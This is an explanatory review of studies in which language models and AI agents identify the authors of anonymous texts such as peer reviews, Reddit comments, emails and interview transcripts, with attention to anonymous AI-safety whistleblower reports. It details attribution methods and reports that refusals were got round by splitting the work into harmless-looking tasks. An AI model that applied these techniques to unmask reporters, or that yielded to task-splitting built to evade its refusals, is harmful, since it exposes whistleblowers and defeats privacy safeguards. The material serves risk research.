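Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) explain in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* that most methods produce a score that must be calibrated before it can be used as a likelihood ratio, much as a forecaster's "70% chance of rain" needs checking against how often it then rains. Calibration requires pairs of texts by the same author and by different authors, written in conditions close to those of the case. Analysts may not find enough of these for unusual texts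 such as threats, and safety reports are likely to be as difficult. Barlow and colleagues propose a correction that avoids calibration for one method, though it still needs a set of reference texts for comparison. Across 15 collections, including emails and chat logs but no safety reports, their best version beat standard calibration in about 45% of tests.

Precision and recall can't show whether such ratios are sound. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) objects that these measures ignore differences in the strength of the evidence, so a result just over the threshold counts the same as one far above it. Forensic researchers instead use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalises a ratio more heavily the more strongly it favours the wrong answer. A ratio of 35 gets a penalty of 0.04 if the two texts share an author and 5.2 if they don't. The final score averages the penalties, giving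 equal weight to same-author and different-author pairs. A method that always gives a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, scores 1, while the illustrative test scores 0.57.

The prior odds are uncertain as well. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, accepts that Bayesian reasoning can stop people from treating related evidence as independent, but sees serious problems in assigning numbers to priors. Treating all 200 staff as equally likely authors keeps the arithmetic simple, but a manager who remembers which employee asked for filter-off results last year would start from very different odds, perhaps with good reason.

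## Experiments in which a model names the author from a single text

The older methods compare an anonymous text with known writing that an investigator has collected. A large language model may not need that collection, because its training data included much of the public web. In November 2026 Desai and colleagues measured how often current models can name the author of a single text using what they retain from training. By the start of December they had added a much larger test on confidential peer reviews, which are researchers' assessments of each other's papers.

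### The six collections of texts

The researchers gave a model one text and asked who wrote it. The model had to name someone even if it was unsure, quote its evidence and state a confidence between 0 and 1. It had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Lermen and colleagues, by contrast, let models search the web and choose from pools of candidates. The researchers kept their own account details away from the models because, in an early run, a model had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text the account holder had written.

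A model could do well on such a test because it had seen the text in training with the author's name attached. Desai and colleagues therefore used 18,677 texts that were either private or very new. The largest collection holds 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which never revealed who wrote each one. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had access to the reviews as a former ICML program co-chair. He alone ran the tests on them, so his colleagues never saw them. The other private collection has 398 reviews by four of the researchers and two doctoral students.

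The new texts all appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They are 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals, 120 papers on language technology, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words. The researchers removed bylines and reviewers' names and left out Reddit comments that contained the commenter's username or linked to a personal page. They kept citations of the author's own work.

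Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the tests, came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the new texts. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but later stages of its training could in principle have included some of those texts. This problem doesn't affect the private reviews, and Fable 5.2 did better on them than on the Reddit comments or the stories.

### How often the models were right

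The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person or username, excluding the few for which it gave no answer.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Reviews by six volunteers | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
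| Papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Signed journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The first version of the study had private reviews from the six volunteers only, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged in a passage quoted by Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*. Six people who work on this very subject are a poor basis for a general claim. The ICML reviews come from more than 3,000 people, and Fable 5.2 did almost exactly as well on them. (For ICML the researchers accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. With exact matching the figure is 50%.)

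Papers were easier to attribute than the table suggests because any one of the co-authors counted as a correct answer. The journal reviews have the lowest score partly because many appear to be AI-written. A commercial detector flagged about half of them as AI text, and Fable 5.2's accuracy rises to 39% when those are excluded. Its accuracy was 78% on reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals, which tend to use prominent experts.

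Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. The researchers ran Fable 5.2 at a higher reasoning effort, so it reasoned at greater length before answering. That probably explains little of the gap, since in a separate test on accounts familiar to the model, raising its effort from medium to high improved its result by only about one point.

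DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did very badly. It was the only open-weight model in this test, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) likewise found that open-source models attribute texts poorly when given only the candidates' labels, and still not reliably when also given samples of the candidates' writing. An employer that ran an open model on its own computers could analyze a hotline report without disclosing it to an outside AI company. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash isn't the strongest open model, so its score is weak evidence about what an employer could do in private.

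### Which writers a model can recognise

On Reddit, accuracy rose steeply with the number of posts and comments that a user had made in the same forum over a year.

| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| Over 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

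Very active users also wrote more of the test comments. If every user is weighted equally, Fable 5.2's overall accuracy on Reddit drops from 31% to 24%.

Accuracy also varied by forum. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in a forum for anthropology questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train on more text from programming forums to improve their models' coding. If so, engineers who discuss their work online are easier for a model to identify than most people.

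Posting activity is only a rough guide to how much of someone's writing a model has trained on, and the companies don't publish their training data. For a more direct measure, the researchers gave each model a name or username, without any text, and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named the correct author for 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and for none by people it rated 0. On the other collections, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the correct author for about 60% of texts by writers they rated 3 and for 1–4% of texts by writers they rated 0.

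Familiarity ratings predicted whether Opus 5.5 could identify a Reddit account better than posting activity did. In pairs of accounts where it could identify only one, that account had the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and the higher posting activity 78% of the time. One model's ratings also predicted which writers another model would recognise, so the ratings probably reflect something about the writer's public footprint and not just a quirk of one model.

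The evidence on seniority is mixed. Among the six volunteers, Opus 5.5 recognised the two most senior in 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four in 23%. With so few people, the gap could have other causes. Among the thousands of ICML reviewers, how often Fable 5.2 recognised a reviewer correlated only weakly with their number of papers (0.13, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) and their citations (0.11). The outside measure with the strongest correlation (0.31) was how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a large public collection of web text. The number of papers a researcher has published may therefore be a poor guide to how easily a model can recognise them.

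A low familiarity rating does not guarantee safety either. For 16 reviews for the *Nature* journals, Opus 5.5 rated its familiarity with the reviewer below 1.5, yet it named the reviewer correctly in six cases. On Reddit, 70 of Gemini 4 Argon's 126 correct answers were for accounts that it had rated below 1.5. A "no" from a model asked "do you know me?" is useful information, but the text may still contain enough for the model to name the writer.

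More reasoning helped most with writers who were slightly familiar to the models. For 19 Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at low effort to 44% at the maximum. Accuracy was about 90% at every setting for very familiar accounts, and zero for unfamiliar accounts until the maximum setting, where it reached 8%. The main results come from the high setting, one step below the maximum, so they probably understate the risk to people with a small public record. With only 19 accounts, though, the true figure could easily be well above or below 44%.

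Fable 5.2 identified writers more often from longer texts. It succeeded on 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, with about 30 stories in each group. It also did better on ordinary reviews (68%) than on meta-reviews (31%), which are much shorter summaries of other people's reviews, although only two of the six volunteers wrote any meta-reviews. The invented bio-misuse report is less than half as long as the shortest Reddit comment, and many survey answers are shorter still. The study's figures probably overstate how often a model would identify the writer of texts this short, unless the content hints at who wrote them.

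### What the stated confidence adds

Fable 5.2 named the right author for only 27% of all the new texts, but its stated confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers to believe. It stated a confidence of 25% or more in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right.

For every 1,000 texts, that works out as follows:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
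| 25% or more | 250 | 217 | 33 | 87% |
| Under 25% | 750 | 53 | 697 | 7% |

An investigator who ignores every answer with a stated confidence below 25% discards about a fifth of the right names and about 95% of the wrong ones, which leaves a precision of 87% and a recall of 22%. Narayanan and colleagues reached about half that recall at a similar precision. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but Fable 5.2 worked from one text and had no collection of blogs to search.

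Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of a signed review for *Nature Sustainability* but stated a confidence of 27%. A manager who hadn't read the study might take that figure literally and dismiss the answer as a weak guess.

Stated confidence is a much less reliable guide to accuracy with some other models. When stating at least 25% confidence, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were right slightly more than half the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated at least 25% confidence in 72% of its answers, and 7% of those were right. Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, and DeepSeek did so in 5.1%.

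The 87% precision also depends on who wrote the texts, just as precision in a workplace depends on the number of colleagues. The writers of the new texts include bestselling novelists and people who post on Reddit several times a day. If the model correctly named a company's staff a tenth as often, and made confident mistakes at the same rate, 1,000 reports would give about 22 right names and 33 wrong ones, and precision would fall to about 40%. An employer could recover some of that loss by ruling out anyone who has never worked there.

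### A list of 3,672 names

Desai and colleagues next tested whether a list of candidates would help Fable 5.2 name the author. ICML publishes a list of its reviewers without saying who reviewed what, and the 2020 list has 3,672 names. The researchers gave the model this list along with each of 2,000 reviews and told it that the list included the review's author. Accuracy rose from 55% to 76%.

Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. If the model kept to the list, it was right about 90% of the time when the author was on it (76.1 / 84.1). For the other 16% of reviews, every name on the list was wrong. The contractor who isn't on the payroll presents the same problem, and the instruction that the author must be on the list makes it worse.

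The list probably helps by ruling out well-known researchers who didn't review for the conference and by bringing up less famous people the model would not have named unprompted. An employer has an equivalent list in its payroll, and outsiders can piece together part of one from public profiles and the author lists of papers. But ICML's reviewers are mostly people who publish. A list of people the model has no information about would probably help much less, and the experiment did not test one.

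### Refusals

The models rarely refused to answer. The two Claude models refused most often, but did so for fewer than 2% of texts in the main tests. Fable 5.2 named nobody for 6.9% of texts, including those where it called the author "anonymous".

The refusal rate depended heavily on how the researchers accessed the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer to 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through one access route and to 323 through another. The reason it gave most often for refusing was that it might name the wrong person. It sometimes mentioned a peer reviewer's right to anonymity, but hardly ever a Reddit user's.

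The researchers take the higher rate as evidence that developers could make refusals more common. They informed Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing. Refusals would mainly stop casual attempts. They wouldn't affect open-weight models run privately, though the one tested was too inaccurate to be much of a threat.

### Whether style alone is enough

Weinberg quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote that in the small world of peer review "stylistic tics are sufficient to confidently distinguish between" the possible reviewers. A commenter on the post made the more cautious claim that he can often guess an author "just from the topic and style". The study's evidence better supports the commenter's claim. The models saw whole texts, including their content, so the headline results don't show how much style alone can reveal.

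The clearest content cue is a reviewer citing their own papers. Only 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews (7%) do so, but Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 80% of them, against 17% of the rest, and they supplied about a quarter of its right answers. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of self-citation, because most of the reviews that the detector judged AI-written contain no self-citations, and models rarely name the right reviewer for those. When the researchers removed the reviews judged AI-written, Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy on reviews without self-citations rose from 12.5% to 24.6%, still far below its 76% on reviews with them. Self-citation therefore makes a large difference, but the models can often identify reviewers without it.

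To test how well Opus 5.5 could name an author from the topic alone, the researchers gave it different amounts of each of 34 recent papers that the detector judged human-written.

| What Opus 5.5 received | What it had to name | A co-author among its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Two people who work on the problem | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Two people who work on the problem | 53% |
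| Full main text | Two likely authors | 76% |

The model could name a co-author for 53% of the 34 papers from the title and abstract, even though it wasn't asked who wrote them. Using the full text added 23 points, or eight papers. Style can't be credited with all of that gain, because the question also changed and the full text includes the methods, the data and citations that often lead back to the authors' earlier work. The 53% doesn't come purely from topic either, since an abstract already has some style in it.

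The result was very different in a similar test on reviews, where Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28% from the review itself. Many people could have reviewed any given paper, so its subject does little to identify the reviewer. The same is probably true of a safety report that anyone in a large department could have sent. The review also contains the reviewer's wording, expertise and opinions, and this experiment does not separate their effects.

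In Fable 5.2's explanation of the *Nature Sustainability* review, content supplied most of the identifying information and style supplied the rest. The reviewer had written "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher" and took a specialist's position on the Easterlin paradox, the finding that countries don't seem to get happier in the long run as they grow richer. Fable 5.2 wrote that this point "narrows the field to a few specialists", and that the British spelling and slightly non-native phrasing eliminated most of those who remained.

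The pattern was similar across 5,000 of the ICML reviews. Answers tended to be right when the explanation cited earlier research or the reviewer's technical reasoning, and wrong when it focused on the review's form and layout (a correlation of −0.36). This is suggestive, but a model's account of its reasons may not describe what produced the name. A focus on format could also be a result of failing to identify the reviewer, since a model that cannot do so has little else to comment on.

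When another model reworded the six volunteers' reviews but kept their meaning, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16%, so the original wording must have carried much of the identifying information.

### Safety staff who have published little

Desai and colleagues mention whistleblowers among the people for whom losing anonymity would be most dangerous, but none of their six collections contains a safety report. The ICML reviews are the closest match because they are also expert criticism of technical work, written under a promise of anonymity by someone from a limited group. The reviews are also better evidence than the Reddit comments of what happens when the genre changes. A model can match a Reddit comment with thousands of others by the same user in the same forum, but it presumably has to recognise most reviewers from other kinds of writing, such as papers and blog posts.

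Nearly all reviewers publish research under their own names, but only some people who work on AI safety do. A safety researcher with a well-known blog should probably assume that a model can name them. Many others, including engineers, contract red-teamers and people in operations or policy roles, have little or nothing online. The closest groups to them in the study are Reddit users with no recorded activity in the forum, whom Fable 5.2 named 2% of the time, and writers without a profile on the book site Goodreads, whom it named for 4% of their stories. Opus 5.5 did not name the writer of any of the 91 stories by people unfamiliar to it.

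These low figures apply only to a model working from memory. The study does not measure how accurate a model would be if it could read an employer's archive, or if a manager who had read the report asked it to choose between three people the manager already had in mind.

If a model links a report to a pseudonymous Reddit account, an investigator still has to find out who runs the account. That may not take long if the owner has mentioned their city, job and employer over several years of comments.

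An anonymous author can become easier to identify after sending a report. The ICML reviewers wrote their reviews in 2020, years before any of these models existed, but anyone who kept a copy of a review can now test it on models trained on what the reviewers have published since. A junior tester who files a report this year and later becomes a well-known blogger could lose their anonymity in the same way if the report is still in an archive. Deleting the blog would not help against models already trained on it.

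People who publish a lot also risk having a model name them as the writer of a report they didn't write. The researchers required an answer for every text, and a model can only produce names it has learned. When the real writer is an unknown engineer, the model probably tends to name someone better known who works on the same problem. Inside a company, that could be the colleague who blogs about evaluations.

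## Experiments with candidate lists, comparison writing and web search

A language model can rarely identify an engineer who has published nothing from its training data alone. An employer can give the model the engineer's old emails, a short list of suspects, or web access for checking the facts in a report. Researchers have tested each of these, though mostly on scientists, journalists and Reddit users rather than company staff.

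### A knockout tournament among thousands of texts

An employer with years of staff email faces a practical limit, because a model can read only so much at once and compares texts less well as the pile grows. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, get around this with a knockout tournament:

1. A program computes an embedding of every text and keeps the 2,000 texts most similar to the anonymous one.
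2. It shuffles these and deals them into groups of ten. A language model reads each group alongside the anonymous text and picks the two texts most likely to share its author. The other eight drop out.
3. The survivors form new groups and the model picks again, until no more than 20 are left. Starting from 2,000 texts, this takes three rounds (2,000 → 400 → 80 → 16).
4. First place in a group earns 2 points in the first round, 10 in the second and 50 in the third. Second place earns half as much.
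5. The program runs the whole tournament five times with fresh shuffles and ranks the texts by their total points.

The repeats give a text another chance if it dropped out early only because its group happened to contain two close rivals. The knockout rounds also make a large difference. On blog posts, the full method put a text by the right author in the top five 74% of the time, compared with 40% for a version with a single round of grouping. Each run costs about a dollar and takes two to three minutes.

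The table shows how often the ranking included at least one other text by the same author. The last column gives the success rate of 20 random picks.

| Texts searched | Other texts by the same author | Match in top 5 | Match in top 20 | Match in 20 random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference reviews (27,000 to 76,000 a year) | A few | 28% | 44% | About 0.1% |
| 15,000 blog posts | 9 | 74% | 94% | 1% |
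| 8,700 Enron emails | 49 | 74% | 88% | 11% |

The reviews come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes them without the reviewers' names. Nine reviewers submitted 25 of their own reviews and told the researchers how many of the 20 top-ranked texts were also theirs. At least one was theirs in 11 of the 25 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 27% to 63%, and the result depends entirely on the reviewers' own reports.

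The tournament finds anonymous texts that probably share an author. Linking texts this way can do harm even though it doesn't name anyone. Suppose a hotline has received three reports over two years, each too vague to point to one person. Anyone who can link the reports can combine their content cues to try to identify the author.

Topic probably accounts for part of the success. The researchers told the model to compare sentence length, tone and word choice, but the embeddings in the first step mostly capture meaning. Conferences also give reviewers papers in their own field, so two reviews by one person often discuss similar work. Zhang and Zhang didn't test the method with the topic held constant.

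### Enron emails as a stand-in for workplace writing

About 500,000 emails from employees of Enron, an American energy company, became public after it collapsed in 2001. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) describes the version of this dataset that researchers now use to test language models. It omits short emails and removes the sender and receiver from the rest, keeping 50 emails from each of 174 people, with an average length of 197 words per email.

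The email task was much easier than the review task, so the tournament's scores of 88% on emails and 44% on reviews can't be compared directly. Every Enron email had 49 others by the same person in the pool, and the model needed to find only one. The email percentages are all even numbers, which suggests that the researchers tested only about 50 emails.

A second test is closer to the situation of a manager with a short list of possible authors. The researchers mixed the emails of a few people and checked whether the top-ranked email had the right author. It did 85% of the time with two people and 80% with five, compared with about 50% and 20% for guessing. Wen and colleagues' simpler method, which ranked all the emails at once, scored 67% in both cases. These figures probably rest on about 20 trials each. The model was Qwen1.5-72B, an open-weight model from early 2024, so an employer could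 have done this on its own computers nearly three years ago.

Enron's emails resemble safety reports in some useful ways. The writers were colleagues who shared projects and a good deal of jargon, and they wrote for work rather than for researchers. The emails are short, and 174 people is a realistic number of suspects for a mid-sized company.

The Enron test differs from identifying the writer of a safety report mainly in that it matches emails with other emails. A safety report is a different genre from the chat and email in an employer's archive, and older methods lost accuracy when the genre changed. The researchers told the model to look at greetings, sign-offs and changes of topic, but an anonymous report usually has neither a greeting nor a sign-off. Two emails by one person may also concern the same deal, or even belong to the same conversation. Nobody at Enron was trying to hide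 their identity from a colleague. The models have also probably trained on the emails, because they have been public for two decades.

All of this suggests that the Enron results overstate how well the same model would match a report with its writer's emails. But employers hold far more than 50 emails per person and can now use much stronger models, so the net effect is hard to guess.

### Style with topic under control

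Wen and colleagues ran one test in which relying on topic would have misled the model. They gave it pairs of opinion articles by 13 *Guardian* writers and asked whether both articles in a pair had the same author. Each pair was either by one writer on two different topics or by two writers on the same topic.

GPT-4 Turbo did best of the five models. Given 100 pairs of each kind, it correctly identified 51% of the same-author pairs and wrongly matched about 18% of the different-author pairs. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 3, far below the 35 in the invented test for the company of 200. Among ten equally likely colleagues, such a match would raise one person's probability from 10% to about 24%. Another model, Baichuan2-Turbo, labelled nearly every pair "same author". Both models are old, but the test gives reason to suspect that much of the accuracy reported on blogs or email comes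 from topic.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes SALA, a method meant to make a model better at judging style by giving it measurements. A program counts features such as the number of different words, the average sentence length and the amount of punctuation. The model adds a short description of the tone and style. GPT-4.1 then receives the figures for an anonymous article and for a known journalist, and judges how likely it is that the journalist wrote the article.

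In the easiest test, one journalist wrote half of the articles and others wrote the rest. Results were scored on a combination of precision and recall, on which guessing gets about 0.5. SALA scored 0.67 when given ten of the journalist's earlier articles to learn from and 0.83 when given 500. Without the measurements, the model scored only 0.68 even with 500 articles, and when it compared articles one pair at a time, it judged nearly all of them to differ greatly in style. SALA's score stopped improving at around 300 articles. An employer could easily collect 300 messages from most office workers, but outsiders rarely could.

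A score of 0.83 is still weak evidence against an individual. If the method makes both kinds of error equally often, the likelihood ratio is about 5. If 200 staff were equally likely to have written the report, a match to one of them would leave a 2% chance that this person wrote it. The score fell to 0.36 with ten target journalists instead of one.

SALA did much worse without a list of suspects. When the model had to find candidates on the web, its list of 20 names included the real author for 1.2% of articles, and the full process never ranked the real author first. With a prepared database of journalists, the list included the real author for 78% of articles, and the full process ranked them first for 7.8%. Even when the real author was among the candidates, SALA ranked them first only 12.5% of the time.

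Because SALA relies on counts rather than the words themselves, it comes closer than the tournament to measuring style alone. However, newspapers edit their writers and impose a house style, so SALA may partly be detecting differences between newspapers, which would not help to tell two colleagues apart.

### Choosing between five names

A manager may suspect a few people but have none of their writing at hand. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested a similar situation with research papers. They gave language models a paper's title and abstract, along with the names of its last author and four other people who worked on related topics. The models had no samples of these people's writing, so they could use only what they had learned about them in training. The papers all appeared after the models' training data ended.

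Qwen2.5-72B ranked the right person first for 42% of papers and Llama 3 70B for 40%, about twice the roughly 20% expected from random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, were right 11% of the time. Eleven right answers out of 100 is too few to be just bad luck, so something about the test probably worked against them, perhaps the way they spread their scores over the names. Chance is therefore a safer baseline than the human result, which Gloire and Mitra use when they report a nearly fourfold advantage for the models.

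The models succeeded mainly by matching the paper's topic with a person's field. Qwen's accuracy rose to 69% when the four wrong names came from unrelated fields. Llama's accuracy fell from 40% to 37% when the wrong names were found through a different database, which seems to have matched the topics more closely. People on one safety team would be even harder to tell apart by topic, and some of them may not appear in a model's training data.

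Being little known may not protect someone on a short list, though. The models did almost as well at picking out a paper's least-published author as its most-published one. A model with information about the other four people on the list may be able to rule them out, as Fable 5.2 probably did with the list of ICML reviewers.

Both models in this study are open-weight, and their training data ended in 2023. Current models would probably do better, at least on people who publish.

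### Matching people by facts

Identifying an author doesn't require comparing writing if the facts in a text match someone's public profile. Lermen and colleagues built a four-stage method that works this way. In one experiment, they started with a person's LinkedIn profile and looked for their account on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

In the "extract" stage, a model reads everything each Hacker News user has posted and summarises what it reveals, such as jobs, cities and interests. In the "search" stage, a program turns the summaries into embeddings and finds the 100 accounts, out of about 89,000, that most resemble the LinkedIn profile. In the "reason" stage, a cheap model picks the most likely match from the 100 or rejects them all, and a stronger model checks the chosen pair in detail. In the "calibrate" stage, the researchers use the stronger model's stated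 confidence to decide which matches to accept.

The researchers knew the right answers for 987 LinkedIn profiles because the users had linked to them from Hacker News. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1% of the accounts at 99% precision. At the same precision, the search stage alone found 4.4% and the full method found 45.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from having a model read and weigh the candidates.

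The same approach did poorly when there was less to compare. The researchers tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' activity in a large film forum with their activity in five smaller ones, using only opinions about films. Recall at 99% precision was 2.8%. At 90% precision, it was 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A safety report is a single text with perhaps four or five usable facts, but a fact like "re-ran the bio-misuse evaluation on the second checkpoint" applies to far fewer people than a liking for a popular film.

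Lermen and colleagues also tried a simpler approach in which an AI agent searched the open web. They gave it a summary of a Hacker News user's posts, without names or links, and asked who the user was. The agent correctly identified 226 of 338 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Among 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice in software engineering, the agent identified only nine. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, many of these users' posts contained little to distinguish them from other engineers.

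People who link their accounts to their real names probably reveal more about themselves than people who want to stay hidden. The researchers accept that this may make their recall figures too high. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real cases, since a cautious method should be no more prone to wild guesses about an ordinary user. That argument is weaker inside a company, because colleagues share an employer, a city and often a project, so the wrong colleague can fit almost every fact in a report.

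### How the number of candidates changes the result

Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn experiment with different numbers of Hacker News accounts to choose from. The right account was always among them.

| Accounts to choose from | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 89,000 | 55% |

Recall falls slowly as the candidate pool grows, so searching a whole website instead of one company lowers it less than one might expect. A company of 200 lies between the second and third rows. But the smaller pools were random samples, and 200 colleagues have far more in common than 200 random Hacker News users. An employer would also need a reasonably full profile of each employee.

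The researchers also varied the prior probability that the person was among the candidates, using Reddit users whose comments they had split into an earlier and a later half with a year's gap between them. They report that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the method could identify 9% of the users with a match at 90% precision.

That last figure is very uncertain. To reach 90% precision with so few real matches, the method could wrongly name someone for only about one in a million of the users without a match. A single false match among the 5,000 such users in the test would have cut precision to about 4%, so the method must have made none. But a method with a true error rate of one in 2,000 could also make no errors in 5,000 attempts, and its precision would be only about 2%. The experiment shows that the method makes few false matches, but 5,000 users are too few to establish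 that the error rate is low enough for a search in which almost nobody has a match.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Of the public texts tested so far, these most resemble a confidential conversation about someone's job. The script for the general workforce group included an assurance that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some of the scientists interviewed criticised their collaborators, and others described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow.

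Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 in which the scientist seemed to describe published work. Li had an AI agent search the web for that work, and it found the publication in six cases. Each transcript took about four minutes and cost under 50 cents. Some of the six publications were theses, which have a single author. In other cases, the publication only narrowed the search to a group of co-authors.

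Several scientists revealed the decisive details gradually, in answer to the interviewer's follow-up questions. Each answer was harmless alone, but together they described one project. The same could happen to a reporter who answers questions through a hotline's secure inbox.

Lermen and colleagues then ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They rejected the other two because the transcripts contradicted the academic profiles in some ways. For the remaining 22, the agent refused or gave no name.

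Nobody outside the interviews knows the right answers, so these counts all depend on judgement. Li read seven transcripts alongside the suggested publications, compared details such as methods, timelines and team make-up, and accepted six matches. In the seventh case, the project was probably still under review, though earlier papers by an overlapping group of authors fitted the description. This kind of check is good at catching clear mismatches but less good at distinguishing a scientist from a close collaborator who did much of the same work.

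Two later studies covered all 1,250 transcripts. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53 as identifiable (4.2%), including some that point only to a small group, such as a paper's authors. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, count 43 (3.4%). Their first search gave a confident answer for 124 transcripts, but in 60 of these the agent had found Anthropic's published dataset. They searched again up to four times for each person the agent named and kept a match only if the same name came up at least three times. This removes random errors but not errors that a model repeats from run to run, as Fable 5.2 did on Reddit comments.

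An overall rate of 3% or 4% averages over large differences between people. Most participants described ordinary office work that thousands of others do. For scientists who described a particular publication, the rate was about one in four. A report about a specific evaluation of a specific model is more like the scientists' descriptions, but the matching facts would be in the company's files, not on the web.

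When Li told Anthropic about the matches, the company replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts. It called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It later clarified the dataset's description but had left the transcripts online as of 8 January 2026.

### Invented interviews with real people

Wen and Li created a test with known answers. They picked 822 people who had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit under their own names, and collected facts from web pages those people had linked to. A model then wrote an invented interview with each person about using AI at work, in the same format as Anthropic's interviews. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, and blocked results from the Reddit forum during the searches.

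The five best of the 15 set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. A model had written all the interview answers, so they contained none of the person's own style, and the agent identified people from facts alone.

In six of the set-ups, 89% to 97% of the high-confidence answers were correct. Kimi K3, for example, correctly named 39% of the people with high confidence when it could search the web, and 12% when it couldn't. In about half of its correct answers with search, it either found the name in the results or never searched for that name. In the other half, it had already guessed the person and searched to confirm the guess.

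These results matter for employers who want to keep an investigation private, because two of the five best set-ups used open-weight models (Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash), whereas the only open-weight model in the tests of memory alone did very badly. The safeguards on commercial models offer limited protection. Li got past them by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks, and SALA's developers found that the model usually refused only when openly asked to unmask someone.

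The 822 people had all sought public attention, so we can infer little about a typical employee from the 48%. Professors were the easiest to identify. On average across the set-ups, about half of them were named confidently and correctly. The figure for actors was 6%, even though they are also public figures. A professor's field, university and publications are easy to look up and rarely match anyone else, whereas many actors share the same film credits.

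Finding the right page was the hard part. When the search results included the person's name, the models identified them 91% of the time, but even the best set-up found the name for only 53% of the interviews. An outsider who searches the web for "eleven of the refusals came from the output filter" will probably find nothing. An employer could instead let an agent search its calendars, test logs and chat, where that detail may lead directly to a name, but none of these studies tested this.

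### What the designs can and can't separate

The experiments differ in how far they separate style from content, and in how the researchers knew the right answers.

| Test | What the model worked with | Style or content | How researchers knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament on reviews | Other anonymous reviews | Both | Reviewers identified their own |
| Tournament on Enron emails | Other emails from the company | Both | Original sender details |
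| *Guardian* pairs | Two articles | Mostly style | Bylines |
| SALA | Measurements of style | Mostly style | Bylines |
| Five names | An abstract and the model's memory | Mostly content | Published author lists |
| Hacker News and LinkedIn | Facts in profiles | Mostly content | Users had linked the accounts |
| Anthropic's interviews | Facts and web search | Mostly content | Researchers' own judgement |
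| Invented interviews | Facts and web search | Content only | Researchers chose the people first |

The two tests that come closest to isolating style give likelihood ratios of about 3 and 5. They used older models than the best tests of content, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to style. Still, the pattern fits the evidence from peer reviews, where models did best when the text revealed what the writer knew and worked on. Lermen and colleagues treat content as their main signal and suggest combining it with style in future work. An employer could already do that, for instance by using the facts in a report to narrow 200 staff to five and then comparing their emails with the report.

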